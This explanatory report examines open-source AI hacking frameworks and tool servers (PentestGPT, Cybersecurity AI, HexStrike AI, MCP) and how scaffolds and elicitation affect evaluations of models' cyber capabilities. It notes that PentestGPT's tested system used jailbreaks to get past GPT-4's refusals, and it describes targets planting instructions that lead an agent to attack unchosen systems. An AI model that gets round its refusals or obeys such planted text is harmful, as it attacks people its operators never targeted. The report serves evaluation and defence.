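# Open-source hacking agents and tool servers as a baseline for testing AI cyber capabilities

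## What turns a language model into a hacking agent, and why does it matter for testing?

A hacking agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it operate a computer and look for security weaknesses in other computers. Some of this software, such as PentestGPT and Cybersecurity AI, comes as a complete package that organises the work once the user adds a model and names a target. HexStrike AI is narrower and provides security tools to an AI application that the user already runs. Security professionals use programs like these to find weaknesses before criminals do, but anyone can download them, including criminals.

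AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous cyber capabilities, and the results can determine who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. These tests always measure a model together with the software that testers put around it, so the same model can score differently with different software.

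### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open a file or contact another machine. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next action.

Suppose a student sets up a practice machine at home and gives an agent the task of describing what the machine offers on the network. The model first outputs a request to list the running services. The surrounding program runs the check and adds the result, say a web server and a database, to the text the model receives in the next turn. The model then outputs a request for the web server's version. After receiving that result, it may request a check of the database, or write its description and stop. A conventional script could run the same checks, but its author would have had to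 fix their order in advance, whereas the model's second request depends on the result of the first.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of security exercises from Stanford University for testing agents, divide each turn into three steps:

1. Act: the model receives the agent's memory and produces a response that contains an action.
2. Execute: the software carries out the action on the practice system, which changes the system's state and yields an observation.
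3. Update: the software adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next turn.

Only the first step uses the model, but the other two, which are ordinary software, can determine whether the agent succeeds. The Cybench agent's memory held only the initial instructions and the last three exchanges, so a result from the second turn was gone by the sixth unless the model had copied it into a later response. In the main test, the agent also had to finish within 15 turns.

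### Model, scaffold, tools and operator

The scaffold is all the software around a model that makes it an agent: its standing instructions (prompts), its memory, its tools and any division of work among several copies of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for any additional software that helps a model with a task, such as a calculator.

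Tools are the part of the scaffold that acts on the outside world. Examples are a command line, a web browser and a scanner that lists a machine's services. Many security tools are older than language models and work without them. Zhang and colleagues mention Metasploit, an open-source program for automated security testing that defenders adopted widely, knowing that attackers could use it too.

A hacking agent still has a human operator who picks the target, pays for the model and decides what to do with the result, even though both the *International AI Safety Report* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) define agents as systems that work with "little to no human oversight". The operator also chooses between a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and refuse requests, and an open-weight model, whose parameters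 anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

An agent framework is a scaffold packaged for others to download and run. A tool server supplies only tools, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program offer tools to any compatible AI application.

| Component | With an agent framework | With a tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The user connects one | The user connects one |
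| Loop, prompts, memory, division of work | The framework supplies them | The user's AI application supplies most of them |
| Tools | The framework supplies or connects them | The server supplies them |
| Target, permission, budget | The operator decides | The operator decides |

A tool server therefore leaves the planning largely to the model and to whatever application the model runs in.

### Penetration tests, CTF tasks and solve rates

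A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Because the system is real, nobody knows beforehand how many weaknesses it has. This makes it hard to use the test to measure an agent's ability, since we can't tell what share of the weaknesses the agent missed.

Evaluators mostly test hacking agents with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Each task is a small system with a deliberate weakness and a string of characters, the flag, hidden behind it. Submitting the flag solves the task, so a program can do the marking. Cybench (Zhang et al.) consists of 40 such tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering cryptography, web security, forensics and three other categories. The time the fastest human team needed in competition serves as a measure of difficulty and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

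The solve rate on Cybench is the share of tasks for which the agent submits the right flag. In 2024, the best result from a single attempt per task was 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. Anthropic later ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and it solved every task every time. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models. Nor can the benchmark be used to compare scaffolds on such a model, since a better scaffold cannot raise a score of 100%.

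When a model attempts each task more than once, its solve rate can be computed per task or per attempt. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. The model solved 12 of them at least once (24%), but succeeded in only 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). The per-task rate is more relevant to a patient attacker who can try each target about 25 times, while the per-attempt rate is closer to the chance that a single try succeeds.

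The usual notation is pass@1 for the chance of success in one attempt and pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that an agent solves one time in ten therefore has a pass@10 of about 65%. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, because a model that misinterprets a task once tends to do so again. Extra attempts therefore usually help less than the formula predicts. Even so, a solve rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

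Zhang and colleagues note that a capture-the-flag task typically tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may chain several weaknesses together. Some evaluators therefore add cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines.

### Whose score is it?

Zhang and colleagues also ran two models under four scaffolds and counted the best of three attempts. The standard scaffold required the model to write reflections and a plan before each action. The second dropped this requirement, the third gave the model a more flexible terminal, and the fourth added web search.

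| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Actions only | 15% | 12.5% |
| Flexible terminal | 20% | 10% |
| Web search | 20% | 15% |

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these differences amount to between one and three tasks, too few to rank scaffolds by. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tie under the standard scaffold, but with the flexible terminal Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves twice as many tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that richer tools give a model more options and also more ways to go wrong. If so, a scaffold's effect depends on the model using it, and the solve rate measures the two together.

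More elaborate software is not always better, either. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried successive scaffolds on the same GPT-4 model with 195 mostly non-security tasks. The success rate rose from 30% with the simplest scaffold to 38% with the most sophisticated, a difference within the margin of error. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of coding agents, tested the parts of a scaffold separately. Better tools added 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory added 5.6, while changing only the prompt subtracted 2.3.

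*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) concludes that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how the testers set it up, is a claim about only one testing configuration. Readers often cannot tell what that configuration was. Among the academic papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited in full text, only 21.2% disclosed whether the testers had switched the model's reasoning on.

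### Elicitation, its gap and the public baseline

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers techniques including better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. None of them requires training a new model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some such enhancements gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. That estimate is old and isn't specific to hacking, but it explains why elicitation worries evaluators. Far more people can afford to improve the software around a leading model than the very few who can afford to train one.

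Part of elicitation is removing failures that METR's guidelines call "spurious" rather than real. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions and the model then fails the task, the failure is not evidence about the model's ability, and the evaluator should fix the bug and rerun the task or count the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure may be real. METR asks evaluators to provide the "best available scaffolding + tooling", though it describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

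Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers tune a scaffold on the same tasks they use for scoring, the score will not carry over to new tasks, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do with better elicitation. Nobody can measure it completely, because nobody knows the best possible elicitation. When someone gets more out of the same model, that shows only the gap's minimum size. The external testers of Claude Mythos Preview called their results a lower bound because performance was still rising when the model reached its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could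 reach. It also listed the release of new agent frameworks among the events that might justify testing a model again.

Although that ceiling is unknown, anyone can measure the public baseline below it, which is the performance a model reaches with the best tools that anyone can download. Suppose an evaluator's own scaffold solves 20 of 40 new tasks (50%) with some model. The best downloadable framework solves 26 (65%) with the same model and token budget, and a specialist team with private software solves 30 (75%). The elicitation gap in the evaluator's result is then at least 25 percentage points, and anyone could close 15 of those with public tools.

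The public baseline rises whenever somebody publishes better software, even if the model stays the same. Scaffolds suit some models better than others, so testers need to try several frameworks with each model to find it. AISI points out that attackers differ widely in their ability to apply elicitation techniques. A downloaded framework narrows that difference, because its user benefits from elicitation that somebody else has already done.

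### Open source and merely public

Whether a model or program is open source depends on its licence. Bengio and colleagues call a model open source only if its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. People can also download an open-weight model, but its terms may be much stricter. The same distinction applies to software, since a developer can put a hacking agent's code on a public website and still forbid commercial use or redistribution.

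The public baseline depends on which tools are available, regardless of their licences, because a person willing to break into a company's network will ignore licence terms. A testing organisation has to respect them, so it may be unable to lawfully use a tool that any criminal can run.

Evaluators who publish a solve rate have chosen a scaffold, perhaps without much thought. Must a test use tools at least as good as those an attacker can download?

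## How do the open-source hacking frameworks work?

PentestGPT is a good first example because its developers measured where language models go wrong in a penetration test, then designed components to deal with those failures. The software appeared in 2023, and *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the tests behind it.

### Why models lost the thread

Deng and colleagues chose 13 practice machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms for penetration testers. Seven were easy, four medium and two hard. The researchers split the route to full control of each machine into steps, such as listing its network services or exploiting one particular weakness. This produced 182 sub-tasks, so a model that completed only some of the steps on a machine earned partial credit. Three certified penetration testers worked through the machines independently to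 check the steps.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard then attempted the machines without a framework. The models couldn't run anything themselves, so a human expert carried out their suggestions, including obvious mistakes, and typed the results into the chat. GPT-4 gained full control of five machines, Bard of two and GPT-3.5 of one.

The models handled many single steps well, such as interpreting a scanner's output, finding a weakness in source code and proposing a sensible next action. They had more trouble keeping track of a whole test. The most common cause of failure, accounting for 74 cases, was that earlier results had dropped out of the text the model could take in. GPT-4's limit was 32,000 tokens, very roughly 24,000 words, and the output of a single tool could run to thousands of tokens.

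The models also tended to continue with whatever came last in the conversation. They pursued one service until nothing was left to try and neglected others they had found earlier. One practice machine required combining findings from two services. GPT-4 found the weakness in the first but never connected it with the second, and got stuck. In another 55 cases the commands were wrong, and some called for tools that don't exist.

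### Three modules and a tree of tasks

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each a separate conversation with a language model. Deng and colleagues took the idea from human teams, where a lead tester keeps the overall plan and junior testers do single jobs without knowing the rest of it.

The reasoning module acts as the lead tester, keeping the plan and picking the next sub-task. The generation module receives only that sub-task, in a fresh conversation. It first expands the sub-task into detailed steps, then turns each step into an exact operation, because models that went straight to the operation made too many mistakes. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before the other modules receive them.

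The plan is a tree of tasks that serves as the system's memory. Each task has attributes, such as "completed" or "to do". For a practice machine with a web server and a database, the root would be the whole test, with a branch for each service and individual checks under each branch. The software stores the tree as an indented list, which a language model can read and edit as text.

After each result, the reasoning module updates the tree and checks that only the leaves, which are the lowest-level tasks, have changed, since one action can only affect the status of those tasks. If the model has altered anything else, it has to redo the update. The module then collects the open leaves, estimates which is most likely to lead to progress and passes that one on.

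The tree is far shorter than the raw results it summarises, so the model can still process the state of the whole test late in the test. The module chooses among all the open leaves, so a service found in the first hour can still be picked in the fifth.

In this first version, the user still carried out every operation and pasted the results back in. The user could also question the plan or correct the tree by hand.

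### What "228.6% more" means

Deng and colleagues reported that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5, a figure that is easiest to understand alongside the results for the other combinations they tested.

| Sub-tasks completed, out of 182 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42 | 87 |
| Model with PentestGPT | 50 | 138 |

The 228.6% figure is the increase from 42 sub-tasks completed by GPT-3.5 alone to 138 completed by PentestGPT running on GPT-4, so it includes the benefit of switching to a better model. With GPT-4 on both sides, the increase is from 87 to 138, or 58.6%, which the paper also reports. That figure is a little uncertain because another table in the paper lists 95 sub-tasks for GPT-4 alone, which would make the increase 45%.

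With the framework, GPT-4 completed 51 more sub-tasks and GPT-3.5 only eight more, so the scaffold helped the stronger model much more. GPT-4 also completed eight of the 13 machines, up from five. No model completed either hard machine, with or without the framework. Deng and colleagues note that their design does not expand a model's knowledge of vulnerabilities, which the hard machines required.

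They also tested PentestGPT with one module switched off at a time, using GPT-4 throughout. It completed 115 sub-tasks without the parsing module and 100 without the generation module. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning module's tree. Without that module, PentestGPT completed only 74 sub-tasks, fewer than GPT-4 on its own. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the generation module's long output, which crowded the conversation when there was no plan to organize it.

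The researchers then tested PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines that were active at the time, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts (34%) and on five of the ten machines at least once, for $131.50 in model fees. In a capture-the-flag competition with submissions from 248 teams, its score would have placed it 24th. GPT-4 sometimes refused to produce hacking content, so the system that Deng and colleagues tested included jailbreaks, wording that gets round a model's refusals.

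### From adviser to unattended agent

The version of PentestGPT available in 2026 works very differently. According to its project page, it now runs on top of Claude Code or Codex, the general-purpose coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents let a model read files, write software and run commands on a computer. PentestGPT takes the coding agent through three stages and passes the findings of each stage to the next. In a capture-the-flag task, the stages are reconnaissance, exploitation and writing up the solution. In a penetration test, they are listing the target's systems, identifying vulnerabilities and writing a report.

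PentestGPT's autonomous mode runs with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (August 2026). The original three-module design is still available as a separate interactive mode, which supports models from more companies, as well as open-weight models running on the user's own computer.

The coding agent now provides much of the scaffold, including the loop and the ability to run commands. The project adds the stages, the security instructions and, according to its website, an isolated software environment with more than 20 security tools preinstalled.

 

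PentestGPT's developers ran a small test of how much the three stages add and recorded it in the change notes of the project's code repository, *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*. Four models attempted ten medium and hard targets, once with the three stages and once as a plain coding agent that received the same instructions in a single turn.

| Targets solved, out of 10 | Three stages | Plain coding agent |
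|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 | 4 |
| Total, out of 40 | 21 | 22 |

Ten targets are too few to rank the two set-ups for any one model. Still, the totals show no benefit from the stages, and the plain agent used about 40% fewer tokens with the two OpenAI models. The developers have since built another design, in which a supervisor assigns work to an executor and a database tracks progress.

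Deng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had added monitoring modules to track the tool's use and prevent misuse. The current version sends anonymous usage statistics to the project by default, but users can turn it off.

### The XBOW benchmark

PentestGPT's best-known recent result is solving 90 of the 104 tasks (86.5%) in the XBOW benchmark. XBOW, which sells an autonomous hacking agent, wanted to compare its agent with professionals. According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the company had several penetration-testing firms write new capture-the-flag tasks, each a small web application. Because the tasks were new, no model could have learned their solutions in training. XBOW (2024) announced in July 2024 that its own agent had solved 85% of them.

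That protection ended when XBOW released the tasks to the public, as *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) announced in November 2024. Models trained since then may have seen the tasks and other people's solutions. A score of 86.5% from December 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of ability than a score of 85% from July 2024.

The benchmark has also become harder to run because its tasks rely on old software packages, some of which are no longer available at their usual addresses. When the security vendor 0sec (2026) tried to build all 104 tasks in April 2026, 39 failed because of problems like this. Anyone who runs the benchmark now has to repair those tasks or leave them out, and two scores are comparable only if both testers handled them the same way.

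Testers also differ in how much they reveal to the agent. Shannon, another open framework, reportedly solved 100 of 104 tasks (96.15%), but it could read each application's source code, which an outside attacker normally can't. PentestGPT's project page describes its figure as a historical research result that doesn't guarantee how the current agent will perform.

### A second attempt at the planning problem

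Two years after the first PentestGPT paper, some of the same researchers studied which of its ideas were still useful. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs of five open-source frameworks, including the original PentestGPT. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it properly. In the other 58%, it had the tools and knowledge it needed but made mistakes in planning or memory, such as losing a password it had found earlier or committing too soon to one line of attack.

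The original PentestGPT raised GPT-4's result by about half but did not improve the results of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. Its modules made up for the short memory of 2023's models, and newer models can take in far more text. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the original PentestGPT solved 53% of the XBOW tasks, while a plain agent with a command line solved 54%. Both gained full control of eight of the 13 machines from the first study.

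Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT v2, which appears to be separate from the release that scored 86.5%. It describes 38 security tools to the model in a fixed format, so that faulty requests fail before they run. It keeps discovered facts in a database outside the conversation. It also retains the tree, but now estimates how difficult each branch is:

difficulty = w₁H + w₂(1 − E) + w₃C + w₄(1 − S)

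Here H is the estimated number of steps left, relative to the other branches, E is the strength of the evidence so far, C is the share of the model's text limit already used, and S is the success rate on that branch. The four weights add up to 1. The agent gathers more information when the difficulty is high and attempts the attack when it is low. It drops a branch that stays very difficult after several attempts.

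The researchers added the parts one by one to the plain agent, with GPT-5.2 as the model, to find out what each contributed. GOAD, the third benchmark, is a practice company network with five machines.

| Configuration | XBOW tasks | First study's machines (13) | GOAD machines (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty-based planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
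| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on XBOW tasks, which typically take one to three steps. On the network, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, better tools alone made no difference, and the gains came from planning and memory. A framework's XBOW score is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do against a whole network.

The highest XBOW result, with Claude Opus 4.5, was 91% in the best of three runs and 89% on average. The best older framework reached 61%. The older frameworks ran with their original tools and default settings, so the difference doesn't come from planning alone.

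v2 added 31 points to a plain agent, while the three stages of the downloadable version added nothing, most likely because the starting agents differed. The plain agent in the 2026 paper had a command line and a simple memory that kept only recent text. Claude Code and Codex already contain a good deal of general engineering for tools and memory, so a security framework has less to improve.

Old practice machines have published solutions, which can inflate scores, so Deng and colleagues also entered v2 in a 2025 HackTheBox season with 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. It completed ten of them and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines but neither of the two in the highest class. The difficulty estimate does not separate branches that need an original idea from hopeless ones well enough here, so the agent gives up on both.

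### Cybersecurity AI: agents, tools and handovers

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company. Several of CAI's developers also worked on the first PentestGPT. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework, which lets users run ready-made agents or assemble their own.

An agent in CAI is a language model with a set of tools and instructions for one role. The paper describes three agents: a red team agent that tries to gain control of a system, a bug bounty agent that looks for weaknesses in web applications, and a blue team agent that defends systems. All three can run commands and code, and the bug bounty agent can also search the web, but they differ mainly in their instructions and goals.

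Handovers let one agent pass a task to another. For example, one agent might exploit a weakness, a second look for the flag and a third verify it. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, a shorter version of the paper from 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues call such an arrangement a pattern and define it as a tuple (A, H, D, C, E) of the agents, the handovers between them, their dependencies, the constraints on them and the order of execution. Users can change the division of work in CAI, whereas the developers fixed it in PentestGPT's first version.

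The user can also interrupt an agent at any time, give it advice and let it continue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider this essential and call fully autonomous security systems premature. They report that timely human help raised success rates, especially in cryptography and reverse engineering (analyzing programs without their source code).

The same paper proposes a scale of four autonomy levels, based on which phases of the work the software can carry out by itself.

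| Level | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | no | no | no | no | Metasploit |
| 2. LLM-assisted | yes | no | no | no | PentestGPT (2024) |
| 3. Semi-automated | yes | yes | yes | no | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4. Cybersecurity AI | yes | yes | yes | yes | CAI |

Mitigating means applying a countermeasure to the weakness. The developers placed only CAI at the top of their own scale, even though they also say full autonomy is premature. The scale makes more sense as a list of functions. A level 4 system includes all four, but may perform them badly or need a person's help. PentestGPT has also changed since 2025, and its current version scans and exploits unattended, which would put it at level 3.

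### How good are CAI's results?

The most quoted claim about CAI is that it works 11 times faster than humans, at 1/156 of the cost. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared it with the best human participant on each of 54 capture-the-flag exercises. CAI's times totaled about 31 hours, and the humans' times totaled almost 15 days.

A few exercises account for most of that difference. On three puzzles that HackTheBox rates "very easy", the fastest human times were between two and five days, while CAI needed a minute or less. These three make up 64% of all the human time in the comparison. A very easy puzzle shouldn't take days, so the clock was probably running while no one was working on it. Without the three puzzles, CAI's advantage drops from 11 times to about four. The cost comparison has the same flaw, since it multiplies the human times by an hourly wage. The researchers also used whichever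 combination of model and pattern had performed best on each exercise, which a user facing a new target can't know in advance.

CAI did worse against humans on 11 complete HackTheBox machines, where many players race to be first. The fastest human beat CAI on ten of them. In total, the fastest humans took about 16 hours and CAI took about 27. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider these machines the more realistic benchmark.

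CAI has also competed against other AI systems in live contests. In the "AI vs Human" contest, organised by Palisade Research, it solved 19 of 20 challenges and came first among the AI teams and in the top 20 overall. Other AI teams also solved 19, but CAI ranked above them because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. In a larger contest, CAI was 22nd after three hours, with 30 of 77 flags. Its developers stopped it then, and it finished 859th of 8,129 teams.

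None of these results shows how much the framework contributed, because none compares the same model on the same tasks with CAI and with something simpler. The paper does report the reverse experiment, which ran CAI's simplest agent, with one prompt and one tool, on seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 of 23 tasks, and the weakest model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, solved eight. The software was the same for every model, so the difference of 11 tasks came from the model.

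The bug-bounty test has a similar gap. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who report security weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave two groups a week to search real bounty programmes with CAI. One group, whose members mostly had no security background, reported six weaknesses. The other, made up of three professional bug hunters, reported four. The developers conclude that CAI lets non-professionals find significant bugs at rates comparable to experts'.

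However, no group worked without CAI, so it's unclear how many of the ten findings it made possible. The organisations' replies were also modest. Of the non-professionals' six reports, two repeated weaknesses already reported, one was classed as informative only, one was rejected and one was acknowledged. The paper lists no reply to the sixth. Three of the professionals' four reports were still awaiting assessment, and the fourth was outside the programme's scope. The test shows that people without security training could use the software to produce reports that a company had to read, but not that they matched experts.

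### CAI's licence and paid edition

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI's code is available under an MIT licence "for research purposes", but the standard MIT licence allows any use, including commercial use. The company's product page, Alias Robotics' *CAI*, also describes the free edition as free for research.

Companies that want a commercial licence can subscribe to CAI Pro. It includes unlimited use of Alias Robotics' own security models, subject to fair use, and features that the company describes as "6+ months ahead of open source". The company gives no measurement of how much these features improve performance. It does publish results from contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time, where CAI scored 751 points and Claude Code, in joint second place, scored 286. But CAI ran on the company's own models in those contests, so the comparison again can't separate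 the effect of the framework from that of the model.

If the claim is right, the developers already have a more capable version than the free edition. An evaluator who tests a model only with free software would be using a version at least half a year old, while any paying customer could use the newer one.

### What the frameworks of 2026 share

Besides PentestGPT and CAI, frameworks available in 2026 include PentAGI, Strix, Cairn, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. All of them run a general language model in the same kind of loop.

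The fullest overview of such designs is *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026), which covers mostly academic systems and none of those five. It compares 20 frameworks, including PentestGPT and CAI, on seven features: a planner, lasting memory, retrieval of reference documents, reflection on past actions, tool use, several cooperating agents and human oversight. Nine use a single agent. All nine have a planner and run tools, but none has full lasting memory. The other 11 divide the work among several agents, and T Y and Nath describe a general trend toward this design.

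PentAGI follows the same pattern. According to the software directory AppSec Santa, it coordinates four sub-agents that work in sandboxes, which are isolated environments on the user's computer. PentestGPT's ready-made environment also separates the agent's commands from the user's own files. It comes with the tools installed, so the user doesn't have to install them, a tedious job that used to require some expertise.

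That separation matters because a hacking agent constantly reads text from the system it is attacking. T Y and Nath warn that the system's owner can plant instructions in a web page or a service's reply, and that the agent may follow them. In the worst case, the agent would attack a target that its operator never chose. Dividing the work among several agents gives such instructions more ways to spread, since each agent acts on messages from the others.

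The model is usually the easiest part to replace. PentestGPT's interactive mode supports models from seven companies and local models, and Alias Robotics lists more than 300 models for CAI. A framework that nobody has updated for a year can therefore become more capable when a better model comes out. But by then the framework may add nothing to what the model can do alone, as PentestGPT's original design shows.

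## What does a tool server add?

PentestGPT and CAI give the model stages or roles to follow. A tool server provides little such guidance, so its results depend heavily on the model and the AI application connected to it.

### How a model calls a tool

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it has become the usual way to connect AI applications to other software. Its developer kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which announced the fifth version of the standard.

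The specification for that version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example. Suppose a user asks an AI application about the weather in New York:

1. The application requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs. The weather tool has one required input, a location, which must be text.
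2. The application gives the model this list along with the user's question. The model outputs a request that names the weather tool and gives "New York" as the location.
3. The application passes the request to the server.
4. The server checks the input, runs the tool and returns the result, which is 72°F and partly cloudy.
5. The application adds the result to the model's text. The model then answers the user or requests another tool.

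A tool server keeps the same agent loop but adds a standard format for requests and results. A security tool, such as a network scanner that takes an address as input, can use this format.

Programmers call inputs like these typed, because the definition fixes each one's kind of value. If the model enters a departure date that has already passed, a travel tool can return an error such as "departure date must be in the future", and the model can correct its request. On a command line, a similar mistake may produce a page of help text, or the program may run with the wrong setting.

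MCP does not keep track of what happened earlier. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model has to include in every later request. Losing track of earlier results was the most common failure in the first PentestGPT study, and MCP by itself does not prevent it.

The protocol also does not ensure that a person supervises the model. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that a human always be able to refuse a tool request, and the current version repeats this. Because this is only a recommendation, a developer can build an application that runs every request without asking.

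### From M times N to M plus N

Before MCP, developers typically wrote a separate connection for every pairing of an AI system and a tool. Weights & Biases' *The Model Context Protocol (MCP) by Anthropic* describes this as the M×N problem, in which M models and N tools require M × N connections. With a shared standard, developers connect each model and each tool to the standard once, which takes M + N connections. Five AI applications and 150 tools would then need 155 connections instead of 750. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C, which replaced many different cables.

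Developers adapt the application to MCP rather than the model, so a new model can use an old server, with no further work on the tools, as soon as a compatible application offers that model. HexStrike AI's version 6.0 dates from August 2025. The *hexstrike-ai* package page for Kali Linux, a Linux system made for penetration testers, still listed that version in June 2026. Anyone who connected a newer model in the meantime had a more capable agent with the same server.

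The M × N arithmetic exaggerates the benefit for hacking tools, though, because many of them run from a command line, which was a common interface long before MCP. A model that can type commands needs only one connection to a terminal to reach every program installed there. Kali Linux distributes a 56-kilobyte server, *mcp-kali-server*, that does little more than let a model run commands on a Linux terminal.

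### What HexStrike AI contains

HexStrike AI connects AI applications to more than 150 existing security tools. The tools cover networks, web applications, passwords, cloud services, software analysis and forensics. The project description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *hexstrike-ai* (2025), lists five compatible applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, plus any other MCP-compatible agent.

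Other developers wrote these tools, and users install them separately. The figure of 150 is a little generous, because the list includes several tools under more than one heading and some everyday utilities, such as a program that prints the readable text in a file.

The software has two parts. A small MCP program forwards the model's requests to a larger server, which runs the tools, stores results for reuse, manages running processes and handles errors.

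HexStrike AI's developers advertise "12+ autonomous AI agents", but most of the twelve they list don't sound like agents in the sense of a language model running in a loop. One monitors performance, another detects limits on how often a website accepts requests, and a third keeps the system running when a part fails. Kali Linux's list of the software that the package requires includes no language-model library. This suggests that the "agents" are mostly conventional code, although such code could contact a model over the internet.

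The decision engine is the component closest to a planner. It analyses a target, selects tools and adjusts their settings.

| Part of the work | Done by |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the user's request | Model |
| Choosing a tool | Model, or the decision engine if the model calls it |
| Setting the tool's options | Model or decision engine |
| Running the tool, storing results, handling errors | Server |
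| Interpreting results and choosing the next step | Model, with suggestions from the server |

The security company Check Point described the server as an "orchestration brain", according to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, Check Point credits an "abstraction layer" with translating vague commands into precise steps. Much of that translation must happen in the model, because under MCP the server receives only a tool's name and inputs, which the model has already worked out from the user's sentence.

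### New ability or convenience?

How much a tool server adds depends on what the model could do before. It adds a lot to a chat application without a terminal, which can describe a network scan but can't run one. Connecting the server turns that application into an agent. Claude Code and Codex already have a command line and can call the same security tools once someone has installed them. For these coding agents, the server adds only tool descriptions, input checks and tidier results.

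A long list of tools doesn't seem to help much. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking frameworks on tasks from the XBOW benchmark. One of them, CyberStrikeAI, scored similarly with its full set of tools and with a reduced set. When specialised tools were missing, the frameworks relied more on general ones and wrote short Python programs. This worked less well on hard tasks.

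The same study used two general coding agents as baselines. With only simple prompts and general tools, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code scored 69, higher than most of the specialised frameworks.

A large tool server also takes up part of a model's context window. Many applications load every tool's description at the start, even if the model won't use the tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* notes that descriptions and results can use more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. Results can also use many tokens because the model may have to copy them from one tool to the next. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, moving a two-hour meeting's transcript from one service to another could add 50,000 tokens.

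Anthropic's remedy is to let the agent look up only the tool descriptions it needs and write code that calls the tools. In the company's example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The agent then works much more like one with a command line, which can read a program's instructions when needed and pass output directly from one program to another.

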